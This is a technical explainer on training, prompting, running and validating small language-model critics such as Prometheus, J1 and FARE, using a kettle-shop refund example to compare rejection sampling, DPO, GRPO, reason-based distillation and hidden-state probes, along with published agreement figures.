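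The filter is weaker than it looks when there are only two possible verdicts. If the critic can't tell which of two drafts is better and guesses four times, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Almost every such pair therefore stays in the training set, with a critique that reached the right verdict by luck. With five possible scores, the chance falls to 59%. A team could tighten the filter by keeping only examples on which at least two or three of the four judgements are right, but it would lose the harder ones.

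Xu and colleagues kept the hard examples but ordered each batch from easiest to hardest. The critic trained first on inputs where all four judgements had been right and last on those where only one had been. For the 8-billion-parameter critic, this raised the score for finding faulty steps in mathematics from 53.43 to 58.03 and left pairwise accuracy almost unchanged.

They also removed the critique from some of the kept judgements, so that the critic would learn to give a verdict without a critique when asked. These examples train only the verdict, whereas in the others most of the tokens are critique. The best share of verdict-only examples varied without a clear pattern, and they settled on 40% for the smaller critic and 60% for the larger.

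Training raised the smaller FARE's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult answer pairs, from 48.29% to 55.71%. This shows that the recipe as a whole works, but not how much of the gain comes from rejection sampling, because FARE also used far more data than most other critics.

### Preference optimisation: learning from wrong judgements too

Rejection sampling throws away the incorrect judgements. Preference optimisation uses them as examples of what to avoid. The critic writes several judgements of the same input, and a program pairs one that reached the correct verdict (*y*⁺) with one that didn't (*y*⁻). In the kettle case, *y*⁺ might say that draft B wins because it includes a prepaid label, and *y*⁻ that draft A wins because it apologises. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then lowers this loss:

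*L* = −log σ( β × [ log (π_θ(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log (π_θ(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

π₀ is a frozen copy of the critic from before this training. Each fraction shows how much more or less probable a judgement has become since then. The loss falls when the correct judgement gains on the incorrect one. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the critic may drift from the frozen copy.

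The loss depends only on the gap between the two judgements, so it can fall even when both become less probable. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning first, both for this reason and because a critic's judgements can't be sorted until it produces them in a readable format. EvalPlanner, a critic that plans its evaluation before carrying it out, alternates between the two methods.

DPO's preference pairs can also become outdated during a round of training. Developers usually collect them before the round begins, so by the end the critic may be learning from mistakes it no longer makes.

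### Reinforcement learning: rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning avoids stale examples by having the critic write new judgements throughout training. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained critics with 8 and 70 billion parameters in this way, using an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each input the critic writes a group of judgements, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

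*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes judgements with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. Suppose the critic judges the two kettle drafts four times and correctly picks B in three. The mean reward is 0.75, so *A* is about +0.58 for each correct judgement and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every *A* is zero and the critic learns nothing from that input. The training data must therefore contain inputs that the critic gets wrong some of the time, but not always.

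The reward can also target a known fault, such as the critic's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. To discourage this, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. They added a reward that the critic receives only if it picks the better answer in both orders, the same standard as consistent accuracy. They also tried rewarding the correct output format, but this brought no noticeable improvement.

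J1 needed only 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 5,000 mathematics questions, the worse answer had the wrong result. The other 17,000 pairs came from real conversations with chatbots, which have no answer key. For these, a model slightly altered the user's request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse one. The shop could do the same by changing a customer's refund request into a repair request and having a generator answer it. The reply would be polite and well written, but wrong for the original letter.

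The same pairs can also train a critic to score single answers. The critic scores each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and earns the reward if the better answer gets the higher score. This is useful to a team that has pairs but no scores, such as a shop with its old drafts and the corrected replies that staff sent. The scores will rank answers, but nothing in the training ties a 7 to a particular standard, so the shop would still have to work out which score makes a draft fit to send.

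J1 also provides the best available comparison between reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, because EvalPlanner was trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter J1 reached a consistent accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 30.2% for EvalPlanner and 32.3% for the untrained Llama model. At 70 billion parameters the gap between J1 and EvalPlanner was much smaller, 60.0% against 56.6%. The two recipes also use different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that small critics in particular benefit from training on freshly generated judgements.

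RM-R1, another family of critics from 2025, also used GRPO. Its training started from models that had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Imitating R1's reasoning isn't enough by itself to make a good critic. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a Llama model of J1's size that had trained on 800,000 examples of that reasoning, and it scored only 30.5% on JudgeBench.

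Xu and colleagues trained FARE with rejection sampling because they consider reinforcement learning expensive and fragile. They think this is also why most critics trained with reinforcement learning use little data and do a single task. Like rejection sampling, reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict leaves the reasoning unchecked. Some researchers instead reward critiques for how much they help a generator improve its answer.

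### Learning from written reasons

Rewarding the verdict works best when everyone agrees on the criterion, as in mathematics. The verdict on the two kettle drafts depends on whether the critic gives more weight to warmth or to the postage rule. GRPO gives every token in a judgement the same credit, so it can't directly teach the critic which criterion to choose. However, the people who label pairs often write down the reason for their choice.

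Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, found a way to use those reasons. Their method runs the same model in two roles. The *uninformed* copy receives the request and the two answers, as it would in normal use. The *informed* copy also receives the annotator's reason, such as "A wrongly charges the customer for postage". Training then goes as follows:

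1. The uninformed copy writes a judgement.
2. At every token, the program compares the two copies' probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the uninformed copy's probabilities towards those of the informed one.

The loss is the average difference over the *T* tokens of the judgement:

*L* = (1/*T*) × Σₜ KL( π(· | *s*ₜ) ‖ π(· | *s*ₜ, *z*) )

Here *s*ₜ is all the text up to token *t*, *z* is the written reason, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with 0 meaning identical. The informed copy's probabilities stay fixed during each update. After training, the critic no longer needs a reason as input.

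Across 102 judgements, the two copies differed most where the critic chose its criteria. The words that name a criterion made up 0.4% of the tokens but 11.1% of the total difference. This suggests that the written reasons influence the choice of criteria, which a verdict-only reward doesn't address directly.

The researchers then improved the method by ignoring most of the tokens. The annotator's reason makes the informed copy's predictions more certain at some tokens and spreads probability across several options at others. In one example, the uninformed copy gave "Originality" an 83% probability of being the next criterion for judging a story. When the copy was given the annotator's reason, which stressed verifiable details, the probability spread to alternatives including "Correctness" and "Fidelity". The researchers suspected that training on tokens where the reason adds certainty mostly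 teaches the critic to repeat particular words, so they dropped the 70% of tokens where it added the most and trained on the rest.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter critic | Average over two benchmarks | Chat questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct verdicts (a GRPO variant) | 76.14% | 68.91% | 94.01% |
| Written reasons, all tokens | 77.70% | 75.71% | 93.51% |
| Written reasons, selected tokens | 79.04% | 77.95% | 94.10% |

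The last two columns come from RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks. As expected, the reasons helped with chat, where the choice of criterion is open, and made almost no difference in mathematics. The verdict reward did better on the other benchmark's mathematics questions.

Selecting the right tokens also matters. A larger, 30-billion-parameter critic averaged 82.50% with the team's selection, 79.55% with a random 30% of tokens and 79.23% with the 30% where the reason added the most certainty. These results support the selection rule, but not necessarily the researchers' explanation about memorising words.

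The method depends on informative reasons. "B is better overall" would teach the critic very little. If a shop's staff already choose between drafts, asking them to explain each choice in one sentence adds little work and makes the choice more useful.

Hong and colleagues also found that about 35% of the rows in their training data, the public HelpSteer3-Preference set, were exact duplicates after they removed ties and non-English items. Of the roughly 1,553 distinct items left for validation, about 918 also appeared in the training portion, so a critic trained and tested on the original files would look better than it is. FARE's training data draws on the same collection, though its main tests come from elsewhere.

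### Reading the score from a model's internal states

All the methods so far change the model and then read its verdict from the text it writes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, left the model unchanged and read the score from its internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. Their system, INSPECTOR, rests on the idea that a small model may register that an answer is bad even when it can't express this in a written judgement. They built it in these steps:

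1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions from three mathematics and science benchmarks.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.
3. The researchers balanced the scores, which typically left fewer than 100 examples for each score.
4. A small model of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters processed each answer along with the grading instructions, and the program recorded the internal states at every layer.
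5. For each layer, the program combined the states of all the tokens into one list of numbers, in most of the best versions by averaging them, and compressed the list to 50 values.
6. A simple classifier learned to predict DeepSeek's score from these values. The researchers tested each layer separately, then combined up to five of the best.

The classifier is often logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Only the classifier needs training.

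Li and colleagues measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The classifier scored about 80–90% when it only had to separate good answers (rated 4 or 5) from the rest, and about 50–60% when it had to predict the exact rating, where random guessing would give about 20%. On most tasks it scored more than 20 points higher than the same small model did when it wrote out a verdict. Larger models were not always better, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama on some of the tests.

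The comparison with written verdicts is uneven, because the classifier had trained on DeepSeek's scores and the prompted model had not. The high F1 scores also measure agreement with DeepSeek, so a classifier that learned DeepSeek's mistakes would score higher for repeating them. Since a single generator wrote all the answers, the results don't show how well a classifier would judge answers from another generator.

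Even so, INSPECTOR works well as a first check on large volumes of text. It is fast because it processes each answer once and generates no text. With a few hundred scored examples, a team can find out in a day whether it works on their material. It can't explain its scores, so it could be used to hold back suspicious drafts, but a person or another critic would have to identify what is wrong with them.

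### What each method needs

Supervised fine-tuning is a sensible first choice for most teams because it is the simplest method to run and its failures are the easiest to diagnose. Merging is worth trying if the critic has to both score single outputs and compare pairs. A team with many known verdicts but few critiques can move on to rejection sampling, which reuses the supervised fine-tuning code. Reinforcement learning makes sense once a critic trained with simpler methods has stopped improving and the team has the computing power and experience to run it.

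The kettle shop could start with supervised fine-tuning on its altered refund replies. It knows exactly what is wrong with each one, so a short template can supply the critique. If its staff also record a reason whenever they choose between two drafts, the shop will have the data to use Hong and colleagues' method later.

| Method | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Inputs with finished critiques and verdicts: about 8,000 for Shepherd, 100,000 for Prometheus | Ordinary training; Prometheus used eight 80 GB GPUs, and LoRA needs much less memory |
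| Weight merging | One such set for each format: 100,000 scores and 200,000 pairs for Prometheus 2 | Two training runs (Prometheus 2 reports about 800 GPU-hours for training); the merge needs no training |
| Rejection sampling | Inputs with correct verdicts, no critiques: 2.5 million for FARE | Four written judgements per input, about 10 million for FARE, plus ordinary training |
| Preference optimisation | Inputs with correct verdicts: 22,000 pairs for EvalPlanner | Several written judgements per input, plus training against a frozen copy of the critic |
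| Reinforcement learning | Inputs with correct verdicts, hard enough that the critic sometimes fails: 22,000 pairs for J1 | A new group of judgements for every input throughout training; the hardest to keep stable |
| Learning from written reasons | Pairs with a sentence or two explaining each choice | New judgements throughout training, plus a second reading of each one with the reason included |
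| Reading internal states | Scored answers, typically under 100 per score for each quality | One reading of each answer by a small model; the classifier trains on an ordinary computer |

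## Prompting a critic and reading its verdict

A trained critic should receive its input in the same layout as its training examples. Kim and colleagues used one template both to train Prometheus and to run it, so a user fills in the blanks and leaves the rest alone. Here is that template in paraphrase, filled in for draft A, the warm reply that asks the kettle's owner to pay the postage:

| Part, in order | Content for the kettle | May it change? |
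|---|---|---|
| Task description | The critic will get an instruction, a response, a reference answer worth a 5, and a rubric | No |
| Rules | Write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric; then give a whole number from 1 to 5; put "[RESULT]" between the two; add nothing else | No |
| Instruction | "Reply to this customer", then her message and the refund policy | Yes |
| Response | Draft A | Yes |
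| Reference answer | "I'm sorry your kettle has stopped working. We will refund you in full. Please return it with the attached prepaid label." | Yes, but it must deserve a 5 |
| Rubric | A criterion and five levels | The wording may; the labels "Score 1" to "Score 5" and their order may not |
| Last line | "Feedback:" with nothing after it | No |

The criterion is whether the reply gives the right information about the refund and the return postage. The five levels are:

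- Score 1: The reply gets both wrong.
- Score 2: The reply gets one of them wrong.
- Score 3: Nothing is wrong, but the refund or the postage is missing.
- Score 4: Both are right, but the reply doesn't explain how to return the kettle.
- Score 5: Both are right, and the reply explains how to return the kettle.

The critic continues the text from "Feedback:". A good output would be: "The reply correctly promises a refund, but it asks the customer to pay the postage, which the shop pays. So the overall score is 2. [RESULT] 2". A program splits the output at "[RESULT]", stores the first part as the critique and reads the 2 as the verdict.

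Kim and colleagues also put the whole Prometheus template inside the conversation format of Llama 2, the model they fine-tuned. Local software often adds a conversation format automatically and may add the wrong one. Printing the exact text that reaches the critic shows whether it did.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Many people set it to zero for grading to get repeatable scores, but Kim and colleagues found that critics then failed to write meaningful feedback. They used a temperature of 1.0 and allowed up to 256 tokens of output. At that temperature, the same draft can get a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next unless the software fixes the random seed.

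The critique needs checking separately from the score. In one of the paper's samples, a man stands facing a pole just after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. A chatbot answered "east", and Prometheus rightly gave it a 1, but its critique claimed that the man was facing west. Revising the answer to match that critique would have produced another wrong answer. In another sample, Prometheus gave a 5 to a program meant to count how often a particular word appears in a file and praised its error handling, even though the program counts every word.

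### Writing levels that can be told apart

Each level should describe something a reader can find in the answer. The kettle rubric does this, since anyone can check whether a reply mentions postage. Many rubrics only change an adverb from one level to the next. One that comes with the Prometheus code gives a 3 for a "somewhat reasonable explanation" and a 4 for a "mostly reasonable" one, and two careful people could easily disagree about which applies.

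*AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a single author's writings, compared a language-model judge with a human annotator on a scale from 0 to 3. The two agreed on whether an answer was correct or incorrect 82% of the time, and disagreed mainly over the middle scores, 1 and 2.

A structured rubric can still help a lot. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, giving the judge a rubric raised its correlation with an expert's grades from 0.204 to 0.627. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used to elicit quality scores, so the benefit may be smaller for a team that already writes good prompts.

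Splitting a judgement into small items also makes disagreements easier to find. In *VADE* (2026), reviewers with legal and financial backgrounds checked a judge's rulings on 60 answers. They agreed with 96.7% of its rulings on individual items but only 81.7% of its verdicts on whole answers, since an answer passed only if every item did. The first figure looks better than it is because most items passed. Of the 46 items the judge failed, the reviewers also failed 38.

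Prometheus 2 can't fill in such a checklist, score from 1 to 10, or rank five answers at once. Kim and colleagues list these limitations and warn that a critic trained on one or two formats loses the flexibility to use others. The shop can get some of the benefit of a checklist by running the critic twice, once with a rubric for accuracy and once with a rubric for tone. If one rubric covered both, a 3 could mean that the reply was accurate but rude, or charming but wrong.

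Before a rubric goes into the prompt, two staff members should each use it to score about 20 drafts. If they keep disagreeing about whether a draft is a 4 or a 5, they can rewrite those levels. If the difference doesn't matter to the shop, they can leave all five levels in the prompt and treat both scores as "send".

### Supplying the reference answer

Reference answers help a critic in use as well as in training, mainly on questions that it couldn't have answered itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had people label 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. They then asked general models to mark the answers as correct or incorrect, with no reference, with one that the model had written itself, or with one written by a person. The numbers below are Cohen's kappa with the human labels for the two smallest judges:

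| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, both models were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer. A reference written by the model itself helped little, which makes sense because it usually contains the same mistake. Qwen 2.5 7B with a good reference agreed with people more than GPT-4o with model-written references.

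A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct, most of the advantage of human references disappeared. Checking an answer takes less time than writing one (each new finance question, with its answer, took about an hour to create), but someone still has to do it. In MT-Bench, a widely used test set, 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that the team examined were wrong or inconsistent. One gave a triangle an area of 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

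Wrong reference answers led the judges to reject correct answers. A slightly wrong reference could do more harm than a reference answer to an unrelated question, or no reference at all. Judges occasionally noticed the error and graded the answer correctly anyway, but this can't be relied on.

The opposite problem arises when a reference is right but contradicts what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told 13 judges to grade by the new ones. On science questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 91.7% to 72.6% when it was a plausible one. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed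 instructions didn't solve the problem. The accuracy of a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering fell much less, from 99.0% to 85.2% with random replacements.

The two results are consistent if models tend to follow a reference on subjects they know little about and ignore it on subjects they think they know. For a shop, the risky cases are unusual rules and recent changes. A shop that has just extended its refund period from 30 days to 90 should test the critic on a few replies that correctly promise a refund 60 days after purchase.

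Manager-approved staff replies make good reference answers, though short ones can cause errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean statutes, the judge model tended to mark down correct answers that were more specific than a concise official reference. A reference should therefore include the details that a full answer may contain.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, shows a simple way to check the whole setup. For each case, its judges also graded the reference answer, the reference answer to a different case, and an answer that only repeated the facts. In the shop's version, the critic should give the reference reply a 5 and score both a reply about someone else's toaster and a copy of the customer's own letter far lower. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the prompt, the rubric or the critic.

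### Scoring or comparing

When there are several drafts, scoring them is much cheaper than comparing them. For *n* answers:

- scoring takes *n* calls to the critic
- comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2
- comparing every pair in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1)

Scoring ten answers individually takes 10 judgements. Comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the critic sees each pair in both orders, which guards against critics that favour the answer in one position. For a hundred answers, the counts are 100, 4,950 and 9,900.

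Ten answers can't all get different scores on a five-point scale, so scoring often leaves a tie at the top. A sensible compromise is to score all ten, then compare only the best three in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. That takes 10 + 6 = 16 calls. A knockout tournament would find a winner in 9 comparisons, or 18 in both orders, but the result could depend on how the answers are paired if the critic's verdicts are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

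### When the output has no readable verdict

A program should look for the marker in the critic's output and accept only a whole number from 1 to 5 after it. If there isn't one, the first thing to check is whether the critique hit the output limit before reaching the score. Raising the limit fixes that. Long inputs may also be the cause, since Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on at most 4,096 tokens of input and output combined. So the shop should paste in the relevant refund rule, not its entire terms of sale.

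The program can also recognise a few other forms. Kim and colleagues accepted variants such as "Score: 4 out of 5" from the untrained Llama 2 models, though many outputs remained unreadable. They didn't need to do this for Prometheus. They instructed GPT-4 to end the feedback used to train Prometheus with "So the overall score is" and the number, so the program can also read the score there. If that number differs from the one after the marker, the output should count as unreadable.

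After that, the program can ask again, perhaps up to three times, before passing the draft to a person. It shouldn't enter a default score such as 3 or silently drop the draft, because failures may be more common on long or unusual answers. Some models are unsuitable as judges. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 because it didn't follow the output format consistently.

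### Breaking ties and resolving contradictions

To choose between two answers with a critic that only gives scores, Kim and colleagues scored both repeatedly until the scores differed. This always produces a winner, but when the answers are equally good, the repeated scoring takes extra time and the choice is still random.

Averaging a fixed number of samples is better. If three runs give draft A scores of 2, 2 and 3, its average is 2.33, which ranks it above a draft that gets 2 every time. For ten answers this takes 30 calls, fewer than the 45 needed to compare every pair once. For correct/incorrect verdicts, a majority vote serves the same purpose, and Krumdick and colleagues used the majority of five.

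Another method uses the probabilities that the critic gives to each possible score at the point where it is about to write one:

*S* = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*), summed over the scores *s*

Suppose the critic gives a draft a probability of 0.6 for a score of 2 and 0.4 for a score of 3, so its weighted score is 2.4. Another draft, with 0.9 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 1, gets 1.9, although the critic would normally print 2 for both. The software must be able to return these probabilities, and the program should rescale them so that the probabilities of the valid scores add up to 1.

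This needs only one call per answer, but if the critic writes its critique first, the probabilities won't reflect the different critiques it could have written. Once it has written that the draft gets the postage wrong, for example, the score may be almost settled. Averaging several runs captures that variation. Asking for the verdict first avoids the problem, but it differs from the task Prometheus was trained on.

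*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used probabilities to reduce two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, a critic's scores contradict its direct comparisons. For example, it gives draft A a 4 and draft B a 3, then picks B or calls a tie when comparing them, or it gives both the same score and then picks one. In the second, the comparisons contradict each other. For example, A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C, or A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie.

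For scores, the remedy is to ask for a score out of 100, weight the possible scores by their probabilities and convert the result back to the original scale. The formula printed in the paper takes exponentials of the probabilities themselves, which would make 100 possible scores almost equally likely. Code should instead follow the paper's text, which describes first converting the probabilities to logits (the raw values behind them).

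For comparisons, the program adds each verdict's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the critic gives A 0.7, B 0.2 and a tie 0.1 when A comes first, and A 0.4, B 0.5 and a tie 0.1 when B comes first. The usual method records a tie because the two orders produce different winners. Adding the probabilities gives A 1.1, B 0.7 and a tie 0.2, so A wins.

Wang and colleagues tested this on answers to 580 questions, using general models as judges:

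| Judge | Scores contradict comparisons | Sets of four answers with contradictory comparisons | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% → 29.15% | 32.42% → 8.07% | 72.06% → 78.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% → 23.75% | 20.26% → 3.79% | 75.67% → 81.68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% → 14.89% | 7.23% → 1.94% | 80.42% → 81.61% |

The effect on comparisons is large, and the 8-billion-parameter model with the remedy was more consistent than the 70-billion-parameter model without it. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how ties were scored. The usual method records a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, and a tie counted as wrong whenever one answer was better.

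For scores, most of the improvement came from using probabilities rather than from the rescaling. G-Eval, an older method that weights scores by probability without rescaling them, already cut the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model's scores contradicted its comparisons to 25.31%. Prometheus users, who have to stay on the five-point scale, may therefore still benefit from the weighting. But the judges in this test hadn't been fine-tuned as critics, so the size of the benefit for a critic is still unknown. Even with the full remedy, nearly a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's scores contradicted its comparisons, so a team should use only one format for a given decision.

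### Running a critic on one machine

The memory that a critic's parameters take up, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Quantisation reduces it by rounding each parameter to fewer bits:

| Critic | 16 bits | 8 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 8.1 GB |
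| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 12.5 GB |

The critic also needs a few gigabytes of memory for the text it is processing. At 5 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter critic fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB, and a 20-billion-parameter critic fits on a machine with 24 GB.

Mozilla.ai describes a complete set-up in *Local LLM-as-judge evaluation with lm-buddy, Prometheus and llamafile*. It works as follows:

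1. Download a quantised copy of the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus.
2. Combine it with llamafile, a program that packages a model and the software to run it into a single file.
3. Run the file and a small helper program, which together act as a local server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's.
4. Give the server's address to lm-buddy, Mozilla.ai's evaluation tool, along with a file of filled-in prompts. It returns the file with critiques and scores added.

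The company measured what quantisation cost by scoring 320 answers three times with each version and averaging the scores:

| Version | Memory needed | Correlation with the original's scores | Correlation with GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 GB | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 8 bits | 16.3 GB | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 5 bits | 11.7 GB | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2 bits | 7.9 GB | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The first row compares the original with a second run of itself. Even after averaging three samples, the two runs correlated at only 0.78, so the 8-bit version was almost as close to the original as the second run was. The 5-bit version matched the original less closely, but on a small Mozilla.ai test it correlated with the company's manual scores at 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the original. The 2-bit version is worth using only if there is no alternative. The original used 74 GB, much more than its parameters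 need at 16 bits, probably because the software that ran it reserves most of a GPU's memory in advance.

The same job, 960 gradings in all, took these times:

| Hardware | Version | Total time | Time per grading | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | Original | 1 h 20 min | 5 s | $2.95 |
| NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000, 16 GB | 5 bits | 1 h 46 min | 7 s | $1.64 |
| MacBook Pro M3 | 5 bits | 2 h 45 min | 10 s | – |
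| NVIDIA Quadro RTX 4000, 8 GB | 2 bits | 4 h 30 min | 17 s | $1.62 |
| 32 processor cores, no GPU | 5 bits | 8 h 5 min | 30 s | $9.13 |

These early figures are for a critic built on Llama 2, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of hardware than for predicting today's speeds or prices. The machine without a GPU cost half as much per hour as the A100 but three times as much for the whole job. On the laptop, scoring ten drafts would take under two minutes, and comparing every pair in both orders would take at least 15 minutes. A shop that checks each draft before sending it could accept a ten-second wait.

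lm-buddy tracks its input and output files through Weights & Biases, which is normally a hosted service, so the tracking could undo the privacy this set-up offers. A shop with real customer messages should turn it off or run the tracking server itself.

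## How closely critics agree with people and with stronger models

A critic that always returns a readable verdict can still be wrong. The usual evidence of a critic's accuracy is published figures on how often it agrees with people or stronger models, but these figures depend heavily on which answers the researchers tested and whose verdicts they treated as correct.

### Prometheus

The best-known claim for a small critic is that Prometheus agrees with people as closely as GPT-4 does. Kim and colleagues tested this on 45 items, each with its own rubric, drawn from three test sets. Nine crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 5. Scores from the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus correlated with the workers' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model.

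With only 45 items, these correlations are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus, with GPT-4's result well inside it, and 0.11 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prometheus therefore clearly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on these items, but we can't tell whether it was better or worse than GPT-4. The researchers also left out all mathematics and programming questions, where they considered GPT-4 hard to beat.

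They ran a much larger comparison without people:

| Grader | In-domain test, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B (Prometheus before training) | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 |

The June version of GPT-4 supplied the reference scores in the last two columns, so the bottom row measures its agreement with itself. Training greatly improved Prometheus on all three tests, but it beat GPT-4 only on the in-domain test and fell far behind on the other two.

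Part of the gap comes from the training data. Prometheus had learned to recover the in-domain test's intended scores, and its training requests were longer than the questions in the other two sets.

The spread of quality probably matters too. The in-domain test has equal numbers of answers written to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and it is easy to rank a terrible answer below an excellent one. If a critic's scores are typically off by one point and the answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, its scores correlate with the true ones at about 0.82. If half the answers deserve a 4 and half a 5, the correlation drops to about 0.45, though the critic is just as accurate. Spread can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's repeated scores correlated at 0.925 and 0.952. The answers therefore differed enough for a consistent grader to rank them, but Prometheus ranked many of them differently.

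It may seem odd that Prometheus and GPT-4 both agreed so well with people and so poorly with each other. If two graders have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the same human scores, their correlation with each other can't be lower than

*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

On 45 items, Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897 and GPT-4's at 0.882, which means the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.58 or higher. On the full Vicuna Bench and MT Bench they correlated at only about 0.47, so the 45 items must have been easier to agree on than those sets as a whole. Some of the items came from the in-domain test, and none involved maths or code. For unfamiliar material, 0.47 is a safer guess than 0.90.

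The crowd workers also compared critiques, and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mainly for being too general and Prometheus's for being too harsh. Prometheus will therefore probably criticize some drafts that are fine.

### Prometheus 2

The second version has better evidence of agreement with people. Kim and colleagues used FLASK, which has 2,000 answers to 200 questions with scores from human annotators. These are the correlations with the annotators' scores:

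| Grader | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training as a critic | 0.377 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.679 |

The 8x7B version, which isn't small at about 47 billion parameters, did hardly any better here than the 7-billion-parameter version. Both came close to Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, but not to GPT-4. A correlation of 0.55 is useful for comparing two generators' average scores over hundreds of answers, but weak for judging a single draft, because the critic's scores account for only about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in people's scores.

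The 7B critic's agreement with GPT-4 was higher, at 0.666 on Vicuna Bench and 0.548 on MT Bench. Claude 3 Opus agreed with GPT-4 at 0.694 and 0.717 on the same benchmarks. Agreement between two strong models from different companies may be a fairer standard than one model's agreement with itself. By that standard, the 7B critic came close on Vicuna Bench but fell further short on MT Bench.

The team also measured how often each model picked the better of two answers:

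| Test | Mistral 7B, untuned | Prometheus 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B, untuned | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 67.42% | 74.66% | 77.38% | 85.52% | 90.95% |
| MT Bench, human judgements | 63.82% | 70.78% | 71.42% | 71.96% | 79.90% |
| Auto-J Eval | 60.94% | 75.07% | 73.50% | 79.98% | 83.12% |
| Preference Bench (in-domain) | 79.40% | 93.25% | 84.00% | 90.65% | 85.50% |

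"Untuned" means the model was not fine-tuned as a critic. People supplied the correct choices for the first three tests. HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, has only 221 pairs, so its figures for the 7B critic could be off by nearly 6 points either way.

The 7B critic beat GPT-4 by almost 8 points on the in-domain test but trailed it by 8 to 16 points on the others, so the in-domain result alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. Training raised the 7B model's scores by 7 to 14 points on the tests against human judgments, but raised the larger model's MT Bench score by only half a point.

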